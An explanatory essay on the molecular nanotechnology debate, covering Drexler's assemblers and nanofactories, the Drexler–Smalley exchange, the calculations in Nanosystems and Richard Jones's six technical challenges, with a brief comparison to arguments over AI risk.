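# What the molecular nanotechnology debate teaches about arguing over speculative technologies

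## What was the dispute over molecular nanotechnology about?

Molecular nanotechnology is a proposed way of building things, using machines the size of large molecules to put other molecules exactly where a designer wants them. The American engineer Eric Drexler set out the idea in a scientific paper in 1981 and then in a popular book, *Engines of Creation* (1986), where he predicted that such machines would make almost anything cheaply and warned that they might also end life on Earth. Nobody had built one, and for the next twenty years chemists, physicists, officials and campaigners argued over whether anybody could and how much to worry in the meantime.

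### Atoms, ribosomes and assemblers

Matter consists of atoms, which chemical bonds join into molecules. A chemical reaction breaks some bonds and forms others, rearranging the same atoms. The usual unit at this scale is the nanometre, a billionth of a metre. In *Engines of Creation 2.0*, the anniversary edition of his 1986 book, Drexler (2006) compares atoms to beads that snap together, and says that if an atom were a small marble, a fairly complex molecule would be as big as a fist. A real atom is about a ten-thousandth the size of a bacterium, or a few tenths of a nanometre or less.

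Chemists rearrange atoms indirectly, by mixing ingredients in a liquid, choosing the conditions, and letting the molecules tumble until the right parts collide. This works for many products but gives poor control over where on a molecule a reaction happens. Drexler's example is a lumpy molecule with a hundred hydrogen atoms on its surface. Stirring in a simple chemical will seldom remove one particular hydrogen and leave the others in place.

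Mechanosynthesis is the proposed remedy. A machine would hold the large molecule, bring a small reactive one up to the chosen spot, and let the two react. The reaction would be ordinary chemistry, but the machine's positioning, instead of random motion, would determine which bonds form.

Living cells already do something close to this. The ribosome, a cluster of more than fifty protein and RNA molecules, makes the cell's proteins. It moves along a strand of RNA copied from the cell's DNA, and the strand's sequence determines the order in which the ribosome joins amino acids into a chain. The chain folds into a protein, which may serve as an enzyme, a structural support or part of a motor. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, call the ribosome the best-known biological example of the machinery Drexler had in mind. Drexler used it as an existence proof, an existing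 example that shows a kind of machine is possible. It is unclear how much this proves, since a ribosome works in water, handles only amino acids and joins them only end to end.

The assembler in Drexler's 1986 book was meant to escape all these limits. He described a programmable machine that would use almost any of the reactive molecules known to chemists, attach them anywhere on a workpiece, and build nearly any stable structure, including more assemblers. He titled the passage "Universal Assemblers", and some critics took him to mean a machine that could make any object. *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015), a short review by the American grantmaker Open Philanthropy, points out that Drexler denied this in the same book.

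By 1992 Drexler preferred a different design, the nanofactory, a fixed machine that would be desktop-sized or larger. Inside it, rows of tiny devices would join molecules into small parts, and conveyors would carry these to larger devices that would join them into bigger parts, and eventually into a product of ordinary size. Like a 3D printer, it would work from a data file. Drexler estimated in 2006 that a ten-kilogram nanofactory could make ten kilograms of goods in hours or less. The goods could include another nanofactory, but no part of the system would move around on its own making copies of itself.

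That last point was a response to grey goo, the scenario in which self-replicating machines get out of control and consume living matter to make more of themselves. In the 1986 book, Drexler warned that such replicators, which need not be grey or gooey, could spread too fast for anyone to stop them. The passage is archived by the Foresight Institute, which he co-founded to prepare society for the technology.

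### One word, three meanings

Much of the dispute came from the word "nanotechnology" itself. It now most often means the study and use of matter at scales of about 1 to 100 nanometres, which is how the US National Nanotechnology Initiative, the federal research programme, defines it. This definition covers many things that don't involve an assembler, including carbon nanotubes, fine particles, thin coatings, DNA origami (in which strands of DNA fold themselves into designed shapes), and the scanning tunnelling microscope, which physicists use to see and move single atoms.

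Drexler had meant something much narrower. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) reprints an open letter in which he told Smalley that he had introduced "nanotechnology" in the mid-1980s for capabilities that would rest on assemblers. The Japanese engineer Norio Taniguchi had already used "nano-technology" in 1974, for very precise semiconductor processing. Drexler's sense is now usually called "molecular nanotechnology", and its typical machine is the small, mobile, self-copying assembler of his 1986 book.

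When researchers in other fields took over the word "nanotechnology", Drexler renamed his own long-term goal "molecular manufacturing", and later also called it "atomically precise manufacturing". The new name refers to the new design, which uses nanofactories and has no free-roaming replicators.

The difference matters for judging the critics, because a chemist could refute the case for assemblers without refuting the case for nanofactories. Drexler regards his case for molecular manufacturing as stronger than his case for assemblers, and Open Philanthropy could not tell whether the main British report's objections to assemblers also applied to molecular manufacturing. Drexler complained, with some justification, that people kept attacking a machine he no longer proposed. But he had introduced that machine to the public, and he did not publish the alternative in detail until six years later.

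### From Feynman to the official reviews

Both camps traced their work to the physicist Richard Feynman, who addressed the American Physical Society at Caltech on 29 December 1959. In *There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom*, the version printed in Caltech's magazine two months later, Feynman (1960) invited colleagues to enter a new field of physics. He proposed starting with ordinary machine tools and using them to build smaller ones in stages. An operator's movements would drive ten sets of mechanical hands at a quarter of normal size, each of which would make ten more at a sixteenth, and so on, with a pause at every stage to make the tools more accurate. A billion lathes, each 1/4,000 the size of a normal one, would together need less than two per cent of the material in one normal lathe. Feynman expected that very small parts would stick together. He also asked what people could do if they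 could arrange individual atoms in any chemically stable way. He saw nothing in the principles of physics that ruled this out, but he gave no detailed method.

Scientists hardly cited Feynman's talk for twenty years. Drexler came across it around 1980. Feynman had wanted to shrink big machines, but Drexler (1981), in *Molecular engineering*, proposed starting instead with the protein machinery of cells, which already has atomic precision, and building upwards. Interest in Feynman revived only after *Engines of Creation* had made nanotechnology a popular subject.

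| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1959 | Feynman gives his talk at Caltech |
| 1981 | Drexler publishes his first paper on the subject, in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* |
| 1986 | *Engines of Creation* appears; Drexler and Christine Peterson found the Foresight Institute |
| 1992 | Drexler publishes *Nanosystems*, a technical book that grew out of his doctoral thesis |
| 2000 | President Clinton, quoting Feynman, proposes the National Nanotechnology Initiative |
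| 2001 | The chemist Richard Smalley attacks the idea of assemblers in *Scientific American* |
| 2003 | Drexler challenges Smalley in an open letter; *Chemical & Engineering News* prints their exchange in December |
| 2004 | Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering report on nanotechnology and dismiss molecular manufacturing |
| 2006 | A committee of the US National Research Council reviews molecular manufacturing and reaches no verdict on its feasibility |

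### The people and their stakes

Drexler was a research affiliate at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory when his book came out, and he received a doctorate in molecular nanotechnology from MIT in 1991. His scientific reputation depended on the answer more than anyone else's. He also believed that national security depended on it, and told Smalley that a country that failed to develop molecular manufacturing would in effect be disarming itself.

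Smalley, of Rice University, had won a share of the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering fullerenes, hollow cages of carbon atoms. He was a leading advocate of the national research programme. According to Baum, he held that assemblers were physically impossible and also feared that talk of their dangers would turn the public against the whole field. The fear had some basis. Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, had published a gloomy essay in *Wired* in April 2000, and Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* followed in 2002. While defending the programme, Smalley called self-replicating nanobots "an impossible, childish fantasy", a remark the Foresight Institute wearily reported in *Richard Smalley derides concept of nanobots*. Yet he told Drexler that reading *Engines of Creation* in 1991 had started him on nanotechnology. Smalley's interest in the programme and Drexler's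 interest in his own proposal are reasons to check their technical claims, but not to reject them.

Ralph Merkle and Robert Freitas were Drexler's closest technical allies. Merkle, by 2003 a professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, used computational chemistry to explore the reactions and machinery that a nanofactory would need. Freitas wrote a study of grey goo, which he called "global ecophagy", and, with Merkle, a long book on self-replicating machines. They had put years into designs that would be worth little if Smalley was right. Zyvex Labs' *Scientific American (September 2001)* credits both men with helping to write a rebuttal to George Whitesides, a Harvard chemist who had also argued against mechanical assemblers.

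Chris Phoenix co-founded the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a small organisation whose work made sense only if molecular manufacturing was a serious prospect. *Developing Molecular Manufacturing* (Phoenix, 2005) compared possible routes to it. Phoenix had presented an earlier version, by request, to the American committee preparing the 2006 review. He and Drexler also co-wrote a 2004 article about safety. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) summed up the article's message that molecular manufacturing is simpler and more efficient without self-replicating machines.

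The physicists Richard Jones, at Sheffield, and Philip Moriarty, at Nottingham, were sceptics of a different kind from Smalley. They knew the experiments at first hand and did not dismiss the whole idea. Jones expected more from "soft" machines, which work in water like the machinery of cells. Moriarty preferred the "hard" route, in which a microscope tip moves atoms on a surface, but he doubted that anyone could extend it to every material or scale it up to make large objects. Both had an interest in the standing of experimental work. Drexler blamed slow progress on misconceptions and a lack of coordinated effort, whereas Jones blamed it mainly on the difficulty of the science.

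### Five questions

People on all sides were apt to answer one question and suppose that they had answered another. At least five were in play.

1. Does physics allow it? A machine is feasible in principle if no physical law forbids it. Smalley said that physics and chemistry ruled assemblers out. The five people whom Open Philanthropy consulted, Jones and Moriarty among them, generally thought some form of atomically precise manufacturing plausible in principle. But Drexler and Phoenix were two of the five, so this is weak evidence of what chemists at large believed.
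2. Can anyone build it? This calls for an implementation path, a sequence of steps from present tools to the finished technology in which people can actually carry out each step. Jones could not see how soft machines would lead to hard ones, though he could not rule it out either.
3. When? Drexler wrote in 1986 of ten to fifty years, which means some time between 1996 and 2036. The popular book he wrote with Peterson and Gayle Pergamit in 1991 was more careful; a chapter of it, Foresight Institute's *Paths, Pioneers, and Progress*, calls the precise path and timetable unpredictable.
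4. Would it be dangerous? Grey goo got the attention, but a nanofactory could also make weapons quickly and cheaply, and Drexler and Phoenix came to think this the likelier and earlier danger.
5. Who should decide? Drexler wanted an independent scientific review. That raised the problem of whose expertise counted. Smalley told him that the central problem was chemistry, and Drexler replied that the questions went beyond chemistry into systems engineering.

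An answer to one of these questions settles little about the next. The ribosome may show that programmable molecular machines can exist, but not when artificial ones will. Yet within about a page of his 1986 book, Drexler declared assemblers definitely feasible, forecast that they would sweep the world within his readers' expected lifetimes, and warned that waiting to see could lead to millions of deaths. Smalley also combined the questions, but reached the opposite conclusion. His 2001 Scientific American article, *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, ran under a subtitle containing the question of how soon nanobots would come and the answer "never". This treated a question about timing as one about possibility. It also dismissed the danger, because an impossible machine needs no safeguards, though one that is merely far off might.

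The case now comes up in arguments about artificial intelligence, where people again disagree over catastrophes that have not happened and about whose forecasts to believe. In October 2023 Andrew Maynard and Sean Dudley, who study innovation, wrote in The Conversation's *Navigating the risks and benefits of AI* that nanotechnology had been the AI of twenty years before, with grey goo as its existential risk, and they doubted that people in AI were applying the lessons of nanotechnology. The two debates are also directly linked, since *Engines of Creation* named "thinking machines" beside replicating assemblers as threats to life on Earth, and Drexler later wrote about advanced AI at Oxford. The comparison is limited, though, because researchers can test existing AI systems, while the people who argued about assemblers had only calculations, comparisons with living cells, and a few experiments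 in moving single atoms.

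## Can calculation show that an unbuilt machine is possible?

Drexler had no assembler to demonstrate, so he made two other arguments that one was possible. In 1981 he compared the molecules in living cells with the parts of ordinary machines. In 1992 he calculated how machines quite unlike those in cells would behave. He called the second method exploratory engineering, or theoretical applied science. It uses established physics and deliberately cautious assumptions to work out what people could build with better tools. Both arguments are stronger than many of his critics allowed, but both are weakest at the step from the soft, wet machinery of cells to the hard, dry machinery that Drexler wanted.

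### The argument from proteins

Drexler's 1981 paper is four pages long and contains almost no mathematics. He reasoned by analogy, and defended this by saying that nobody demands a formal proof before agreeing that a clock could be made of zirconium.

The argument starts with how to make and assemble parts. Biologists had recently learned to write new genes and put them into bacteria, whose ribosomes then made the specified proteins. Proteins with matching surfaces stick together when they meet in solution, so no tool is needed to assemble them. For example, the parts of a ribosome will form a ribosome in a test tube.

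An obvious objection was that a protein works only if its chain folds into the right shape, and in 1981 chemists could not predict how a natural chain would fold. Drexler replied that designing a fold is easier than predicting one. Evolution keeps any protein that folds reliably, whether or not a chemist could have predicted the fold, and mutations accumulate until the protein is only just stable. An engineer can choose sequences that fold predictably. A chain of 1,000 amino acids can have about 10^1300 different sequences, so even if only one in 10^700 folded predictably, there would be far more than anybody could use. In a 1988 note, Drexler reported that chemists had since designed a small protein from scratch, while the prediction problem remained unsolved. The designed protein, alpha-4, had a stability of 22 kilocalories per mole, compared with 4 to 9 for typical natural proteins of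 similar size. Drexler was assessing his own forecast, but it was correct, and for the reason he had given.

Drexler next matched machine parts with molecules. Collagen serves as cable, a bacterium's tail has a motor and a drive shaft, a single chemical bond can act as a bearing, and the genetic system stores and reads programs as a machine tool's controller does. He reasoned that if all these parts exist, people can combine them into an arm that holds a molecular tool. Heat would make the arm vibrate, but only by a modest fraction of the distance between atoms.

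Protein machines need water and a moderate temperature. As a last step, Drexler proposed using them to build a second generation of machines out of compact, strongly bonded material. These machines could work at low pressure and at extreme temperatures, and he speculated that they could make most structures of technological interest.

He also dealt with errors. Some cells copy DNA with about one error in 10^11 units because they check the copy. The final error rate is roughly the initial error rate multiplied by the fraction of errors that the check misses. If a machine gets one part in 10,000 wrong and the inspection misses one fault in 10,000, one bad part in 100 million gets through.

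Drexler wrote that anyone who rejected all this would apparently have to hold that protein design will stay infeasible indefinitely, that complex machines cannot be made of proteins, or that protein machines cannot build the second generation. The first position was already hard to defend by 1988. He could answer the second by pointing to the cell's internal skeleton. His only answer to the third was organic chemists' general success in making unusual molecules, since no cell builds anything like a stiff, dry machine. He also could not imagine a general principle that would rule the steps out. This shifts the burden of proof to skeptics, but a step may fail because of a particular difficulty that nobody has met yet, even if no general principle forbids it.

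### What a ribosome proves

An existence proof is hard to dispute, but people disagree about which proposed machines are enough like a ribosome for the proof to cover them. Jones thought cell biology was Drexler's most compelling argument, and he accepted that it showed people could one day build sophisticated machines at the nanometre scale. But he denied that it supported Drexler's designs. He explains this most fully in Scott, Jones and Moriarty's *Nanotechnology* (2005), the record of a public debate at the University of Nottingham that August.

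Jones's reason was that the machines in cells do not work mechanically. An ordinary pump obeys Newton's second law, in which force equals mass times acceleration. For a protein in water, mass hardly matters. Friction from the water stops it almost at once, and water molecules keep knocking it about, which physicists call Brownian motion. The usual description is the Langevin equation:

m dv/dt = −γv + ξ(t)

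Here m is the mass, v the velocity, γ a friction coefficient and ξ(t) the random force from collisions with water molecules. The left-hand side is close to zero, so friction and random collisions determine how the protein moves. Muscle depends on these collisions to make its molecules change shape. So does ATP synthase, the rotary enzyme that makes the cell's fuel and converts energy with more than 95 per cent efficiency. A diamond machine in a vacuum would have no water around it, and its designer would treat any remaining thermal motion as a problem. The success of floppy machines that exploit this motion is therefore poor evidence that stiff machines designed to resist it would work.

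John Storrs Hall, chief scientist of the molecular-design company Nanorex, gave the best reply. He pointed out that bacteria have propellers and ATP synthase has an electric motor and a shaft, while cats have no wheels and fish have no propellers. Since evolution produced such mechanisms only at the smallest scale, Hall inferred that physics there must favour mechanical engineering. This is a good answer to people who find gears absurd at that size, but a weaker one to Jones, because a shaft can turn in a cell without being stiff, and its motor can rely on the jostling of surrounding molecules.

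A machine can be possible and useful even if no organism has it, because evolution can reach only what small steps lead to. Some people argued that organisms would already have such machines if they were possible and useful. Drexler soundly replied that, by this reasoning, bone must be better than graphite composite and nerves must carry signals faster than wires. We know from the ribosome that a programmable machine can build molecules in warm water, but we can't infer from the lack of diamond gears in nature whether they are possible.

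Jones wrote in Physics World (2004) that he did not think the rigid approach contradicted any physical law, only that it worked "against the grain" of the nanoworld. At Nottingham he said he could imagine it working in an ultra-high vacuum at three degrees above absolute zero. He and Drexler disagreed about whether machines built this way could work in conditions where they would be useful, and a comparison with cells could not settle that.

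### The method of *Nanosystems*

*Nanosystems* grew out of Drexler's thesis, *Molecular machinery and manufacturing with applications to computation* (Drexler, 1991), which he wrote under the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. According to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler, January 23, 2015* (2015), *Engines of Creation* (1986) estimated where the boundary of the possible lay, while *Nanosystems* was meant as a more conservative argument that a narrower range of manufacturing systems is feasible in principle. *Nanosystems* starts with physics (heat, vibration, friction, damage), goes on to bearings, gears, motors and whole factories, and leaves the question of how to develop such technology to the last two chapters.

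Ordinary engineers want the best machine they can build now, while an exploratory engineer wants one that would work if somebody could build it, even if it isn't the best. Drexler's 1992 computer designs use sliding rods instead of electric currents because the motion of a rod is easier to calculate than the behaviour of electrons in a device a few atoms wide. He had called this sort of mechanical computing crude in 1981. But if calculation shows that a crude design would work, its performance is a minimum that better designs could exceed.

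The exploratory engineer next adds safety margins, taking a pessimistic value wherever a number is uncertain, so that the answer is a minimum. In an example Drexler gave Open Philanthropy, a conveyor carries molecules spaced a nanometre apart at 10 centimetres a second, so a device beside it could carry out 100 million reactions a second. Drexler cut this by a factor of 100, to a million a second, to allow for everything else that a factory needs, and still found that a metre-scale nanofactory could make the parts for another in about 1,000 seconds. Such a figure comes from simple division, since a device of a billion atoms that adds a million atoms a second handles its own weight in 1,000 seconds.

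A result with a margin of 100 holds even if the numbers behind it are wrong by up to a factor of 100, but it can still be wrong if the calculation omits an effect, such as the surface atoms of a gear rearranging themselves.

Supporters argued that critics misjudged this kind of work. In Nanotechnology Now, Phoenix described it as a bridge between scientists, who test theories, and engineers, who use only the theories they trust. An essay titled *Theoretical Applied Science* argues that nobody should judge it as product development, and that hopes of early assemblers distract from its real value. That is fair, but work that has nothing to do with the next decade's products cannot support a forecast of when those products will arrive, and Drexler and his allies made such forecasts. Drexler and his co-authors were more consistent in the 1991 chapter hosted by the Foresight Institute, where they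 called the timetable unpredictable.

Most of the book's striking numbers follow from scaling laws, which give the effect of shrinking a machine without changing its shape or material. If a rod is made ten times smaller in every direction, its mass falls to a thousandth but its stiffness falls only to a tenth, so it vibrates ten times as fast. In general, the rate at which a machine can repeat a movement is inversely proportional to its size. A metre-long factory arm that makes one movement a second would make ten million a second if it were 100 nanometres long. Drexler's headline figure was lower, at one million a second.

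The table gives some of the capabilities he listed at the start of the book as apparently both possible and practical. *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems* (Rintamaki, 2024) reproduces the whole list.

| Capability | Figure | In everyday terms |
|---|---|---|
| Placing reactive molecules | to about 0.1 nm | two-thirds of the length of a carbon–carbon bond |
| Building a one-kilogram object | under 10^4 seconds | less than three hours |
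| Doubling the stock of factories | under 10^4 seconds | less than three hours |
| Computing | 10^16 instructions a second per watt | |
| Electric motors | over 10^15 watts per cubic metre | a megawatt from a cubic millimetre |
| Cooling | about 10^5 watts from a cubic centimetre | the heat of fifty electric kettles |
| Tensile strength | over 5 × 10^10 pascals | roughly a hundred times that of structural steel |

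The factory behind the one-kilogram figure has ten stages of steadily larger machines. Freitas and Merkle put its cycle time at about an hour.

These figures are for separate devices, and a designer could not achieve them all at once. A cubic centimetre packed with Drexler's motors would convert a billion watts. Even if the motors wasted only one per cent of that, they would give off a hundred times more heat than his cooling system could carry away, so they would have to be spread thinly. This is not an error in the book, but readers should not take the list as the specification of a single machine.

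### How much an arm wobbles

The most important calculation in *Nanosystems* is of how far heat makes the tip of a molecule-placing arm move. Mechanosynthesis is impossible unless the arm can hold its tip steady enough despite this motion.

Treat the arm as a spring with stiffness s, the force needed to push the tip a given distance. At 10 newtons per metre, a force of a billionth of a newton moves the tip by 0.1 nanometres. Pushing a spring a distance x from rest stores an energy of ½sx². Heat supplies each such spring with an average energy of ½kT, where T is the absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Setting the two equal gives the typical size of the wobble, σ:

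σ = √(kT/s)

At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, kT is 4.1 × 10⁻²¹ joules. With s at 10 newtons per metre, σ is about 0.02 nanometres, around an eighth of the length of a carbon–carbon bond. The wobble follows a bell curve, so large excursions are rare. Suppose a placement fails if the tip is more than 0.1 nanometres off in one direction, which is nearly five times σ. About one placement in a million would then fail.

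If the arm is ten times less stiff, the wobble grows only by a factor of the square root of ten, to 0.064 nanometres. But 0.1 nanometres is then about one and a half times σ, so 12 per cent of placements fail.

| Stiffness (N/m) | Wobble σ (nm) | Placements more than 0.1 nm off |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.064 | 12 per cent |
| 5 | 0.029 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 10 | 0.020 | 1 in a million |
| 20 | 0.014 | 1 in about 300 billion |

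The top and bottom rows differ in stiffness by a factor of 20, which is enough to separate a useless machine from an almost perfect one. Drexler described a minimal assembler of about 20 million atoms which, according to Freitas and Merkle, could tolerate one error in 10^8 operations. If each operation adds one atom, one copy in five would contain a flaw at that rate. At one error in a million, each copy would have about 20 flaws, and at an error rate of 12 per cent it would have over two million.

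The arm's accuracy therefore depends on its stiffness, which is why Drexler's designs use diamond and similar materials. MIT Technology Review's *It's a Small, Small, Small, Small World* explains that nothing is stiffer, because carbon atoms are light and form exceptionally strong bonds with each other. The scaling law that makes a small arm fast also makes it less stiff, so the designer cannot shrink it too far. Drexler's arm is about 100 nanometres long and 30 wide, contains some four million atoms, and has a calculated error rate of one in 10^15. Cooling an arm to 77 kelvin, the temperature of liquid nitrogen, halves the wobble and reduces the failures of the one-newton arm from 12 per cent to about 0.2 per cent.

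The result is just as sensitive to the assumed tolerance. If a reaction needs the tip to be within 0.05 nanometres instead of 0.1, an arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre misses about once in 70 attempts. Freitas and Merkle also warn designers to consider the stiffness of the entire loop from the tool tip to the workpiece, because springs joined end to end are softer than any one of them. If the same arm sits on a mounting of equal stiffness, the combined stiffness is 5 newtons per metre, and the error rate at the 0.1-nanometre tolerance rises from one in a million to one in 2,000.

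The calculation is right, and anyone can check it, but it proves only that heat alone need not spoil the tool's aim. A well-aimed tool may still bond with the wrong neighbouring atom. The surface may shift after the tool leaves, or a stray molecule may reach the tool first. The equation contains no chemistry, and it describes one arm, whereas a factory would need trillions of moving parts that all wobble and have to fit together.

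### Six problems and six tests

Jones (2005) made much the same point, along with five others, in *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology*, a blog post from around Christmas 2005. He was tired of a debate in which one side thought the proposals too obviously flawed to be worth refuting, while the other answered that *Nanosystems* had dealt with everything and nobody had found a mistake in it. For each problem, he named research that supporters could begin at once.

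Freitas and Merkle's replies come from two documents. The first, *Research challenges for the diamondoid mechanosynthesis path to advanced nanotechnology* (2008), replies to a later magazine article by Jones that covered some of the same ground. ("Diamondoid" means diamond and similar stiff materials.) In it, Freitas and Merkle called several of his points "well-known research challenges, not showstoppers". The second, the Nanofactory Collaboration's *Remaining Technical Challenges for Achieving Positional Diamondoid Molecular Manufacturing and Diamondoid Nanofactories*, is their own list of unsolved problems, which includes Jones's and Moriarty's concerns.

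Jones began with the stability of the parts. The gears in the well-known pictures are small clusters of atoms with strained bonds and a great deal of surface. Designers had assumed that a part would hold its shape if every atom had the right number of bonds and no bond was badly bent. But the atoms on a clean surface usually rearrange, and some small diamond clusters form a graphite-like outer layer. Jones asked for proper quantum-mechanical calculations on actual machine parts, followed by simulations in which bonds could break and form. Freitas and Merkle replied that most tiny diamond crystals do not turn to graphite if their loose surface bonds are capped, for example with hydrogen. Yet their own list includes the calculations Jones asked for, and they concede in it that the simpler models cannot give the answer.

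This was the only challenge on which new work soon appeared. Early in 2006 a team including Freitas and Merkle published a computer study in which tools placed pairs of carbon atoms on a diamond surface at room temperature. Brian Wang, a supporter who commented on Jones's post, said that the study had taken over 10,000 hours of computation, and accused Jones of moving the goalposts when he asked for more. But Jones had asked from the start about finished parts, and the study covered only single steps in making one, so he had not changed his demand. The team also chose a favourable surface, diamond's C(110) face, which the Nanofactory Collaboration's list gives as the best-known example of a surface that does not rearrange.

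On thermal noise, Jones accepted Drexler's equation and asked what would happen beyond the tip of the arm. In Nanorex's simulations, gears visibly wobbled even though the software held their mountings perfectly still, and real mountings would move. Jones wanted simulations of fairly complex machines in which the supports moved too. Freitas and Merkle wrote in their letter that diamondoid motors, unlike biological ones, do not need thermal noise to run. That is true of the design, but Jones had asked whether the machines could tolerate the noise.

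The two sides were more evenly matched on friction. Jones agreed that clean diamond surfaces should slide easily, especially when their atoms do not line up. But where he could compare the friction estimates in *Nanosystems* with detailed simulations, he found them "much too low". Small machines have a lot of internal surface, and these would run at very high power, so even modest friction could heat them enough to damage the parts. He proposed applying the previous decade's research on nanoscale friction, then simulating simple driven mechanisms. Freitas and Merkle could cite experiments in which mismatched surfaces had slid with almost no friction. Hall had said at Nottingham that a badly designed device would overheat in milliseconds but a good one could be well over 99 per cent efficient. When the physicist Peter Feibelman objected that the force formulas in such simulations were typically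 terrible unless somebody had checked them against reality, Hall largely agreed, and said he would not trust his life to his own until experiments had verified them.

*Nanosystems* includes an electrostatic motor for power, which works like a Van de Graaff generator in reverse. Jones thought the concept was ingenious but the design unfinished. The rotor picks up charge by electrical contact between two different conductors, but Drexler had not specified which ones, and metal surfaces are especially likely to rearrange. The current has to cross a small gap and varies exponentially with the gap's width, so the parts must be positioned extremely precisely, which makes the wobble a problem again. Jones proposed testing the design by specifying the motor atom by atom and simulating it. Freitas and Merkle's letter contains no such design. Michael Vassar, another supporter, suggested replacing the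 motor with pistons driven from outside. That might well work, but it would give up the power density that supporters liked to quote.

The fifth problem was keeping out stray molecules. The machinery would have to run in a near-perfect vacuum, because a stray molecule could react with a moving part and wreck it. But a factory also has to take in raw materials and deliver products. Drexler proposed a series of wheels with pockets shaped to fit only the wanted molecule, each wheel removing most of the unwanted molecules that the last one let through. If each passes one wrong molecule in 1,000, five in a row pass one in 10^15. Jones called the design a rough sketch. The pumps in cell membranes, the nearest thing in biology, are flexible and far from perfectly selective. Jones asked for a rigid valve, designed in molecular detail, that would exclude water and oxygen with 100 per cent efficiency.

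Nobody could pass this test as worded. Jones himself told a commenter soon afterwards that thermodynamics rules out perfect separation by osmosis, and the same problem applies to any filter. A reader named Jim proposed a "six sigma" standard instead, which in industry means a few failures in a million. That is achievable in principle but perhaps too lax, since a kilogram of diamond contains about 5 × 10^25 atoms, and a few failures in a million would let in about 10^20 wrong molecules. A fair test would base the limit on how many contaminants the design can tolerate. The Nanofactory Collaboration estimates that in a good laboratory vacuum an exposed reactive tip would last about 1,000 seconds before something hit it, but that a sealed box of 10,000 cubic microns at the same pressure would contain, on average, less than one stray molecule.

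Jones discussed the implementation path last and called it the "all-important practical question". Supporters disagreed about which path to take. Freitas wanted to build diamond structures directly, using the microscope tips that already moved single atoms. Drexler preferred to start with protein-like machines in water and work towards hard ones. Jones doubted the second route because the two kinds of machine need incompatible environments and design principles. He asked the supporters to work with microscopists on the first route and to write a concrete proposal for the second.

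The Nanofactory Collaboration answered the first request properly, at least on paper, by listing a sequence of experiments: remove one hydrogen atom from a diamond surface by mechanical force alone, add one, place a pair of carbon atoms, do two such steps at the same spot, and so on up to a three-dimensional object. Anyone can tell whether a laboratory has done these things, and a later section reports how far laboratories have got.

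The second request received a weaker answer. *Nanosystems* has a chapter on paths, in which Drexler works backwards from the finished factory to simpler machines that could build it, and from those to simpler ones still, until he reaches molecules that assemble themselves in water. In 2007 the Battelle research institute and Drexler's allies at the Foresight Nanotech Institute published a roadmap, *Productive Nanosystems*, and Jones agreed to join its working group. But when Open Philanthropy asked Drexler in 2015 about the passage from wet to dry machines, he said that he had not written extensively about it. He suggested that designers could introduce mechanical transport while the machines were still in water and then reduce the water as convenient. The idea is reasonable but falls far short of the proposal Jones had asked for ten years earlier.

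### What "no errors have been found" is worth

The writer Steven Edwards complained that *Nanosystems* contains no blueprint. Drexler never meant it to contain one, and he argued in an appendix that one can be confident of a design while leaving out detail. An engineer can say that a steel bridge will span a certain river without drawing every rivet, because people have built thousands of steel bridges and know that the rivets will not be the difficulty. Nobody has built a nanofactory, so nobody knows which details can safely be left out of its design.

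The claim that the book has no errors therefore carries more weight for some chapters than for others. It carries a lot for the wobble of the arm, where Drexler gave an equation and the numbers to put into it, and a hostile physicist checked the method and agreed. The claim is doubtful for friction, because Jones said he had found estimates that were too low. It carries little weight for the motor and the molecular sorter, because Drexler described them only in outline, and a critic cannot find a mistake in a choice of material that Drexler did not make. By Jones's account, many sceptics also thought the book too plainly wrong to deserve serious argument, so the lack of published errors partly reflects a lack of readers looking for them. Rintamaki, a sympathetic reader with plans for experiments, concluded in 2024 that the mathematics works well enough to be interesting, though the machines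 may be slower or weaker than the book suggests, and that only a handful of relevant experiments had appeared.

Drexler's strongest answer is that a designer needs only one solution to each problem. He wrote in 1981 that each step could be done in many ways, and Vassar's pistons are an example. To use invented numbers, if a machine needs six things to work and each has an even chance, the machine has less than a 2 per cent chance of working. If the designer has three independent ways of doing each thing, each with an even chance, the figure rises to 45 per cent. But the ways have to be independent, and Jones's problems affect one another. Friction makes heat, which loosens surfaces. The motor needs stable surfaces and precise gaps, and nearly every alternative still uses small, stiff parts with a lot of surface. If such parts are unstable, most of the alternatives fail too. The first challenge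 is therefore the most important of the six, and people could have at least partly settled it with the computers they had.

The two sides never agreed on who should have to show that the technology would work. Laurence Eaves, a Nottingham physicist, told the supporters that they kept dismissing showstoppers, and added, "But I don't see any show-starters." Hal, a commenter on Jones's post, was undecided about the technology itself but thought that people who promised so much had to show that it would work. Wang accepted this but objected that nobody could expect volunteers to produce the proof in their spare time. Freitas and Merkle made a similar complaint in 2008. Jones had spoken of fifteen years of intense research on diamondoid machinery, and they said it had received none.

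Jones told his readers to think of the six challenges as his report on a $50 million proposal to develop molecular nanotechnology. He would recommend rejecting it, but suggest awarding $2 million for the preliminary studies and asking the applicants to come back in two years. That seems about right for a design with one sound central calculation and several missing parts.

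## What did the exchange between Drexler and Smalley settle?

From 2001 to 2003, Drexler and Smalley argued in public about whether a machine could do chemistry by moving molecules into place. They settled only that such a machine would not need a separate "finger" for every atom in a reaction. They left open how many useful reactions it could carry out reliably. That was the better question, but Smalley did not put it clearly until his last letter, which ended the exchange.

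### The chemists' objections in 1990

Several of the arguments were more than ten years old by then. In the summer of 1990, the Californian magazine *Whole Earth Review* printed a four-part debate between Drexler and Simson Garfinkel, a science reporter who had studied chemistry at MIT. In *Critique of Nanotechnology*, Garfinkel (1990) wrote that when he showed Drexler's papers to chemists and physicists, many laughed and others refused to comment on what they saw as science fiction.

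Robert Silby, an MIT chemist, objected that Drexler treated molecules as rigid when they bend and vibrate. Drexler replied that all machines bend and vibrate, and that he had calculated how much his own would.

Garfinkel added an early version of the "sticky fingers" argument. A lone atom is so reactive that a robot arm could easily pick it up, but releasing it might take more energy than the machine had. Groups of atoms would be easier to release, but the proteins that handle such groups in cells each fit only one or two kinds, so Garfinkel doubted that anyone could design an arm to grip any kind.

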